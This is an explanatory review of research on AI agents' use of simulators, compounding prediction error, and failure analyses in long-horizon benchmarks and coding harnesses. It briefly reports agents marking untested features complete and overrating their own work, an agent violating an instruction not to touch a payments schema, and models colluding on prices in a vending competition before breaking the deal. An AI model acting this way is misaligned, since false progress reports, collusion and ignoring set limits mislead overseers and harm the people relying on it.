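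In a further test with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, both the text agent and the full version cleared all 183 levels. The text agent scored 96.0% and the full version 98.8%, which left little room for a difference. The full version used 23% fewer actions but cost more than three times as much. A checked simulator therefore improved planning slightly, even for a model that could finish every game without one. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games were public, so its training data may have included information about them.

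### Perfect simulators as tools

An agent that writes a good simulator probably also knows how to use it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) instead supplied the simulator to nine models and tested them on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, navigating a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes in Sokoban. Before acting, an agent could try an action in an exact copy of the environment, so the predictions were always right, and any failure to benefit from them came from how the agent used the copy.

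The results below are averages over the four tasks for six of the nine models:

| | Success without the copy | Success with the copy | Attempts in which the agent used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| **GPT-4o** | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 35% | 27% | nearly 100% |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| **Qwen2.5-VL-72B** | 37% | 33% | 22% |

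Only the two GPT-5 models improved on average. Llama 4 Maverick used the copy most and declined the most. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's success rate fell by 16 points on the frozen lake, where it used the copy in 66% of attempts, and by one point in the navigation task, where it almost never used the copy.

Requiring agents to simulate every action before taking it lowered the average score on every task. Agents that simulated more often also succeeded less often, partly because an agent is likely to simulate more when it is stuck. Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the failures by cause, and it often found agents repeating actions or replanning without making progress. A language model's labels are fairly weak evidence of the cause, but they are consistent with the scores.

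Most of these agents gained nothing from a perfect world model, and the proof that general agents contain world models did not establish whether they would plan with them. Qian and colleagues conclude that the agents are limited by how well they decide when to simulate, interpret the result and act on it. They found that agents often used a simulation to confirm a single guess, and they recommend simulating several possibilities and comparing them.

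The interface may have caused some of the difficulty. As the paper describes it, each simulation starts from the real current state, not from the result of the previous simulation, so an agent can compare its next actions but can't easily work out a long route. In Sokoban, for example, a bad push may look harmless at first and leave a box stuck ten moves later.

The harness also put simulated results in the same history as real ones. The agent had to remember which events had actually happened, so the simulator made its memory task harder. By contrast, GPT-5.5's breadth-first search in m0r0 ran inside a program, which kept track of thousands of simulated positions and returned only the route.

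GPT-5 was the strongest model Qian and colleagues tested, and they included none from Google or Anthropic. Rodionov's results with GPT-5.5 suggest that newer models use simulators better, at least when they write the code themselves. But an agent that has a simulator may still not think to use it. A billing agent with a perfect copy of the company's system could still delete old tables that the nightly export job needs, because it never ran that job in the copy.

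Qian and colleagues also tested agents on questions about pictures, using a video generator as the world model. Access to the generator hardly changed any model's accuracy, and GPT-5 never used it. When agents did use it, vague requests produced ambiguous images, which confused the agents further. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that a video that looks realistic can still be an unreliable guide to action if the generator fails to keep track of hidden facts or cause and effect.

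### How errors grow in a long simulation

For most environments, an agent has no exact copy to simulate, so it has to predict with an imperfect model *f*. In a long simulation, or rollout, each prediction feeds into the next, and no real observations correct mistakes along the way.

Suppose an agent predicts how many jobs will be waiting on a busy server. Each prediction adds an error of at most *ε* jobs. The server also carries forward any existing error, multiplied by a factor *L*. If *eₖ* is the error after *k* steps, then

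*eₖ*₊₁ ≤ *L* × *eₖ* + *ε*

Starting with no error and applying this repeatedly gives *ε*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ᵏ⁻¹), which equals *ε*(*L*ᵏ − 1) ÷ (*L* − 1) unless *L* is exactly 1. If each prediction adds an error of at most one job, the total error has these limits:

| | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***L* = 0.8** | 3.4 jobs | 4.9 jobs | 5.0 jobs |
| ***L* = 1** | 5 jobs | 20 jobs | 50 jobs |
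| ***L* = 1.2** | 7.4 jobs | 187 jobs | about 45,000 jobs |

When *L* is below 1, the server tends to return to its usual load, and old errors fade. When *L* is above 1, a longer queue slows the server, which lengthens the queue further, so a small early error eventually makes the prediction useless. The accuracy of a single prediction is the same in every row, so testing how well a model predicts one action can't show how far ahead it can plan. Huang and colleagues found a similar gap between judging single actions and working out what is reachable.

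A program with the right rules avoids this growth in a deterministic game because it makes no error at any step. That is how GPT-5.5 could plan its long routes in m0r0. But if a rule is wrong or missing, running more simulations won't reveal the problem. For example, a program that doesn't know that a switch closes a door will make the same mistake in every simulation that uses the switch.

Search can make such errors worse, because a planner looks for plans that succeed in the simulator, including those that succeed only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose only one of 1,000 possible routes reaches the goal. The simulator correctly predicts that this route will succeed, but it also wrongly predicts success for 2% of the others, or about 20. A planner that picks at random from the routes predicted to succeed will be right about 5% of the time, even though the simulator is right about 98%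 of all routes. The lucky scripts in machine-learning research are selected for the same reason, and in both cases a larger search creates more chances of selecting an error.

Planners can limit the damage from wrong predictions by simulating only a few steps and then planning again from the real result, as FLARE does. Rodionov's first agent has a program that stops as soon as a result differs from the prediction, which has a similar effect and allows longer plans while the predictions hold. An agent with two rival simulators could also look for a harmless action for which they predict different results, and try it in the real environment before committing to a long plan.

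All of these methods depend on finding a mistake while the agent can still recover from it. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent that makes a wrong prediction usually loses a few actions or has to restart the level. If the billing agent wrongly predicts that deleting the old tables is safe, it will discover the mistake only after the tables are gone.

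## What goes wrong in long runs

Researchers can also watch agents attempt long jobs and classify their failures. This can uncover problems no experimenter thought to test for. But the researchers don't change the agents, so the failure counts don't show how much the agents' scores would have risen with better memory or planning.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, built a benchmark called HORIZON to study what goes wrong in long runs. Their agents used websites, typed commands into an operating system, answered database questions and controlled two simulated robot arms. Of 3,132 runs, 1,995 failed. The agents ran on GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025, so agents from late 2026 may fail for different reasons.

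### How the tasks became longer

HORIZON measures a task's length by the fewest actions needed to complete it. Buying headphones under a price limit might have a length of eight actions, even if an agent takes more because it clicks on the wrong things.

Wang, Bai and colleagues lengthened the operating-system and database tasks by adding steps that no agent could skip, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it. For the websites and the robot arms, they joined separate tasks into one. For example, one agent had to find out what customers thought of a brush and how much the latest cancelled order and the latest pending order cost.

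Success fell steeply as tasks grew. These are the averages for the robot arms over three runs:

| | Shortest tasks | Longer | Longer still | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-mini** | 92.6% | 40.7% | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| **Claude 4 Sonnet** | 96.3% | 25.9% | 11.1% | 3.7% |

Small errors compounding at a steady rate can't explain this. If each of the longest tasks consisted of four independent parts, each as easy as one of the shortest tasks, GPT-5-mini would complete all four parts in about 74% of runs.

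One failed plan suggests why the tasks weren't independent. The robot picks up a cube, then reaches for a second with the same gripper while still holding the first. The plan omits putting the first cube down, a step that neither task needs on its own.

Forgetting can't explain the fall either. The model wrote the whole plan before the robot moved, so, as in the PDDL tests, the agent had no earlier steps to remember. The prompt listed the available actions and the position of every object.

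The way the researchers chose the website and operating-system tasks probably exaggerates the fall in success on them. To make sure the tasks were possible, they started from ones that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. It will solve about 70 of them in one run, so its success rate on those 70 will appear to be 100%. If it tried those 70 again, its success rate would drop to about 70%, even though the tasks hadn't become longer.

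### Seven labels for a failed run

A language model acting as a judge read the failed runs and gave reasons for failure from a list of seven. The examples below apply them to the billing agent:

| Label | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|
| **Environment** | A colleague renames a table, and the agent keeps using the old name | Process |
| **Instruction** | Asked to move "active" customers, the agent invents its own definition of active | Process |
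| **Planning error** | The agent deletes the backup before it has finished copying the data | Process |
| **History error accumulation** | An early copy omits some accounts, and every later table inherits the gap | Process |
| **Memory limitation** | Compaction removes the name of the nightly export job | Design |
| **Catastrophic forgetting** | The agent stops applying the rule about sent invoices | Design |
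| **False assumption** | The agent takes it for granted that every table has a creation date | Design |

Wang, Bai and colleagues classify 72.5% of failures as process-level, meaning they arise as the run unfolds. The other 27.5% are design-level failures, which reflect limits in how engineers built the agent.

These figures don't compare planning with memory, because the groups don't divide the failures that way. In the operating-system tasks, which accounted for almost two thirds of all failures, environment and instruction errors together made up 43% and planning errors 37%. The design group also includes false assumptions, which have more to do with a poor world model than with lost information.

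The 27.5% figure is also doubtful. The paper's appendix lists design-level failures at 20.8% for GPT-5-mini and 6.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Any average of the two must be 20.8% or lower, and weighting them by the number of failures gives about 15%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. One appendix caption also names two older models beside the same counts.

Even with one set of labels, the apparent importance of memory depends on the model. The judge labeled 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures as memory limitation, but only 2.2% of Claude's. Environment errors accounted for 32.5% of Claude's failures.

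Wang, Bai and colleagues let a run have more than one label, because forgetting a constraint can make an agent plan badly. The published shares show little overlap, though. Claude's add up to about 102%, so either a few of its runs received two labels or the figures contain small mistakes. The researchers also conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer, but they break down their published results by domain and by model, not by length.

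To check the labels, two experts independently classified 40 failed runs. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa,

κ = (*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

where *p* is how often two labellers agree and *c* is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.61 between the two experts and 0.84 between the judge and one expert. If chance agreement was around 40%, which is roughly what the overall mix of labels implies, the experts agreed on about 31 of the 40 runs and the judge matched its expert on about 36. The judge may therefore have reproduced one person's way of drawing the lines, in cases where a second person would have drawn them differently.

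Even if every failure were labeled correctly, the counts would be a poor guide to what an engineer should fix, because an agent that fails early never reaches the point where it might forget something. Suppose that 60 of 100 runs fail early through bad planning, and half of the remaining 40 fail later through lost memory. Planning failures would outnumber memory failures three to one. Fixing only memory would raise the success rate from 20% to 40%. Fixing only planning would raise it to 50%, because half of the rescued runs would later fail through lost memory. The gain from fixing planning would therefore be only one and a half times the gain from fixing memory.

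### Rules that an agent has but doesn't follow

Of the seven labels, catastrophic forgetting is the most directly relevant to persistent state. HORIZON uses it for an agent that stops applying something it was told or worked out earlier in the run, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Researchers normally use the term for a neural network that loses old abilities when it is trained on new material.

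In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments schema, the part of a database that holds payment records. Much later, during a clean-up, the agent proposes dropping an index on the payments tables, even though the instruction is still in its context window.

If the billing agent rewrote sent invoices under these conditions, a larger window or a better notes file would not have prevented it, because the rule was already in the model's context. Repeating the rule just before each change to an invoice might work better, as constant reminders kept a counter correct in Serval's test. A company could also set its database to reject changes to sent invoices, which wouldn't depend on the model's attention.

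The paper's definition of catastrophic forgetting is broader than its examples. It also covers constraints that have dropped out of a limited context window or that a retrieval system failed to find, and better storage would help in those cases. An engineer therefore can't tell from a count of these failures whether to improve the storage or the way the agent uses what is stored.

Forgetting looks rare in Wang, Bai and colleagues' own counts, although they call it one of the dominant bottlenecks. Subtracting memory limitation from the design-level total leaves about 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's, and these include false assumptions as well as forgetting. At such rates, the 40 runs that experts checked would contain about one case of forgetting, so there is almost no evidence of how well the judge recognises it.

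The true share of failures caused by forgetting may be higher. The researchers published a short rule for labelling their example runs, under which the labeller checks whether an action breaks an explicit constraint before considering forgetting. An agent that forgot the invoice rule and altered an invoice would therefore get the label "instruction". The paper doesn't specify whether the judge made these checks in the same order.

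*Aegis* (2025) has stronger evidence that agents fail to use information they already have. It counted the failures in which agents running on GPT-4.1 had gathered what they needed but used it wrongly. These made up 88% of failures in retail tasks, 75% in airline tasks and 60% in file-system tasks, but only 33% in tasks with customer-management software.

When the researchers gave the model some of the failed operations on their own, it consistently got them right, so these failures weren't due to a basic inability to perform the operations. The model also applied a domain's rules correctly when it saw them in isolation, but had more trouble when other information surrounded them. The researchers blame distraction by the rest of the context. But presenting an operation alone removes the need to decide what to attend to, as well as the distracting context. The model, GPT-4.1, is also old by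 now.

### How a memory problem can look like bad planning

*AgentSpec* (2026), a study of agents in simulated physical environments, describes similar failures in terms of memory. It reports that many failures happen because the agent loses track of the task's state. The agent misreads its own history, confuses what it has finished with what it still has to do, and gets stuck in loops.

One of HORIZON's example runs fits this description. An agent on a shopping site has to add a laundry detergent to its wish list and report the total of its latest cancelled order. It adds the detergent, opens its order list and reads the total, $365.42. It then decides it still needs to add a detergent and goes back to search for one.

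This mistake could count as forgetting, because the agent acts as if the earlier step had never happened. It could also count as a planning error, because the agent had added the detergent only a few steps before and probably still had the record in its context, yet chose the wrong next action. The run alone isn't enough to decide which label is better.

In *BrainMem* (2026), a GPT-4o agent without a memory system failed 131 household tasks, and the researchers attributed most of these failures to reasoning or planning. With the memory system, the agent failed 75. Planning errors fell noticeably, though the planning model was the same, so some failures labelled as planning errors must have been avoidable with the right information. The memory system may also have given the agent lessons that made planning easier, so the 43% drop in failures doesn't measure the value of records alone.

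Observers can also misjudge the cause of an error when it becomes visible only later. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) notes that a single failed step can set off a chain of others before anyone sees a symptom. If the billing agent breaks the nightly export on Thursday, that day's log shows that it didn't check what depended on the old tables, which looks like careless planning. But the cause might be Wednesday's reset, if the harness failed to carry over the note about the export job. The ARC-AGI-3 replays were hard to interpret for the same reason. ARC Prize diagnosed poor world models in agents, but the harness had been discarding those agents' earlier reasoning.

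Researchers can test a diagnosis of an agent's error by trying to correct that error. *AgentDebug* sorts errors into memory, reflection, planning, action and system errors, tries to find the step that led to the others, and gives the agent feedback aimed at that step. Across household tasks, research questions and online shopping, this raised the success rate by 26% in relative terms, which would take an agent from 40% to about 50%. A wrong diagnosis would presumably help less, so the gain is some evidence that the method finds real causes. But the gain covers all five kinds of error together, and the feedback may contain hints that would help whatever the error was.

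Wang, Pneg and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents*, changed only the way in which an agent sees its history. Their system stores each observation with a link to the event that produced it. Before every decision, it selects the records that bear on each of the user's requirements, up to a fixed length. It leaves the planning to the underlying agent. They compared it with a plain agent that alternates between reasoning and acting:

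| Tasks completed | GPT-5.6-luna, plain | GPT-5.6-luna, organised record | DeepSeek-v4-flash, plain | DeepSeek-v4-flash, organised record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Searching documents** | 62.4% | 73.5% | 68.2% | 62.7% |
| **Repairing code** | 60.3% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 63.3% |
| **Planning trips and shopping** | 10.8% | 12.4% | 6.4% | 11.7% |

With the organised record, GPT-5.6-luna did much better at document search, but DeepSeek-v4-flash did worse. Both models still failed almost nine in ten of the planning tasks, which require plans that satisfy many constraints at once. GPT-5.6-luna solved about six more of the 360 planning tasks with the record, a difference small enough that it could be chance. A disorganised history was probably not the main obstacle in these tasks, although a better way of organising it might have helped more.

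Badly managed history can make an agent much worse. With GPT-5.6-luna, four rival methods, including one that compresses the history and one that assigns context management to a separate component, scored below the plain agent on all three kinds of task. The compression method completed only 10.2% of the document searches. These methods may have been poorly matched to the models or the tasks, but engineers can't assume that adding a memory system will help.

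### Running a vending machine for a year

The failures above come mostly from tasks that an agent attempts in a few dozen steps. Backlund and Petersson (2025) built *Vending-Bench* to test whether agents could stay coherent for much longer. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested that the lack of this ability might be what kept AI agents from working as digital colleagues. In the benchmark, agents run a simulated vending machine. Every part of the job is simple, but their performance often deteriorated over a long run.

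Because the steps are easy, a single hard problem late in the run can't explain this decline. But the decline doesn't show that the agents were losing information, because mistakes in a business have lasting effects. An agent that forgets to reorder stock in March has less to sell in April, so its April results will be poor even if it makes no further errors. A longer run also gives the agent more chances to make a rare but ruinous decision.

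Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, later released Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a full year. According to Epoch AI, the agent manages stock, prices and daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of them dishonest. A run generates many millions of tokens, too many for the context window, so the agent depends on what its memory preserves. Each model's score is its average result over five runs.

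A score of this kind combines bookkeeping, pricing and negotiation into one amount of money. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark for vending businesses, points out that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. A model that keeps excellent records but sets prices poorly could end the year with the same balance as one with the opposite strengths.

Andon Labs has also run a version in which several agents operate rival machines and can email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Sol proposed a minimum price to the others and soon sold below it.

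The agreement may have dropped out of Sol's context, or it may still have been there and Sol overlooked it. Sol may also have remembered the agreement and decided to undercut its rivals anyway, which would be a sign of planning. The prices alone don't show which of these happened.

### Coding agents across many sessions

Companies that sell coding agents see long runs every day and can change the harness when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) covers projects that span many context windows. Its harness used a progress file and a list of the software's required features to carry work from one context window to the next.

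A summary of the post by ericfode, in *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, lists the failures that Anthropic had seen:

- The agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context, leaving half-written code without an explanation.
- A later session saw that a good deal of work existed and declared the whole project finished.
- The agent marked features as complete without testing whether they worked from start to finish.

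Only the half-written code resulted directly from running out of context, and the agent could have avoided it by planning its work in smaller pieces. The agent that stopped too soon could see what earlier sessions had built but misjudged how much was left. A list of unfinished features should help prevent this. Marking an untested feature "complete" is worse, because later sessions will read the false claim in the progress file.

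Some agents also stopped early within a single session. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work prematurely as it neared the limit of its context window. Anthropic's engineers called this "context anxiety" and added resets to the harness. When they ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour was gone and the resets were useless.

Sonnet's tendency to leave projects unfinished depended on how much room it had left in its context window. Someone looking only at the unfinished projects might have concluded that it had forgotten the goal or planned badly. Anthropic's engineers could fix the problem by changing the harness, and a newer model didn't need the fix. Even a correct diagnosis of what stops one agent can therefore become outdated with the next release.

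Anthropic now stores a complete log of each session outside the context window, and the agent's harness can fetch any part of it, such as the events just before a mistake. Anthropic explains that compaction permanently discards information before anyone knows what later steps will need. The log that Fox and colleagues tested on ARC-AGI-3 has much the same rationale. Anthropic reports that the new design responds faster, but doesn't compare success rates with and without the log.

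In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its earlier work on harnesses had raised Claude's performance well above the baseline but had eventually stopped producing gains. It then divided the work among a planner, a generator that builds the software, and an evaluator that judges it. InfoQ (2026) adds that agents often overrate their own work, especially in subjective matters such as design. To counter this, Anthropic gave the evaluator scoring criteria with worked examples.

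The earlier gains ran out, which suggests that a progress file wasn't enough and that an agent's poor judgement of its own output had become a limit. A fresh context doesn't fix this, since a new session can overrate its work just as easily. Separate reviewers also have limits, as the one in StateAct showed.

The gain from the new harness is hard to measure because the reported comparison also changed how much time and money were spent. According to BestHub's *How Anthropic Advances Agent Development*, a single agent spent 20 minutes and about $9 building an editor for retro video games, with a wasteful layout and a broken workflow. The full harness, which added a planner and an evaluator, worked for six hours and cost about $200. A third run, in which a single agent kept a progress file and spent the same $200, would have shown how much of the improvement came from the extra work alone.
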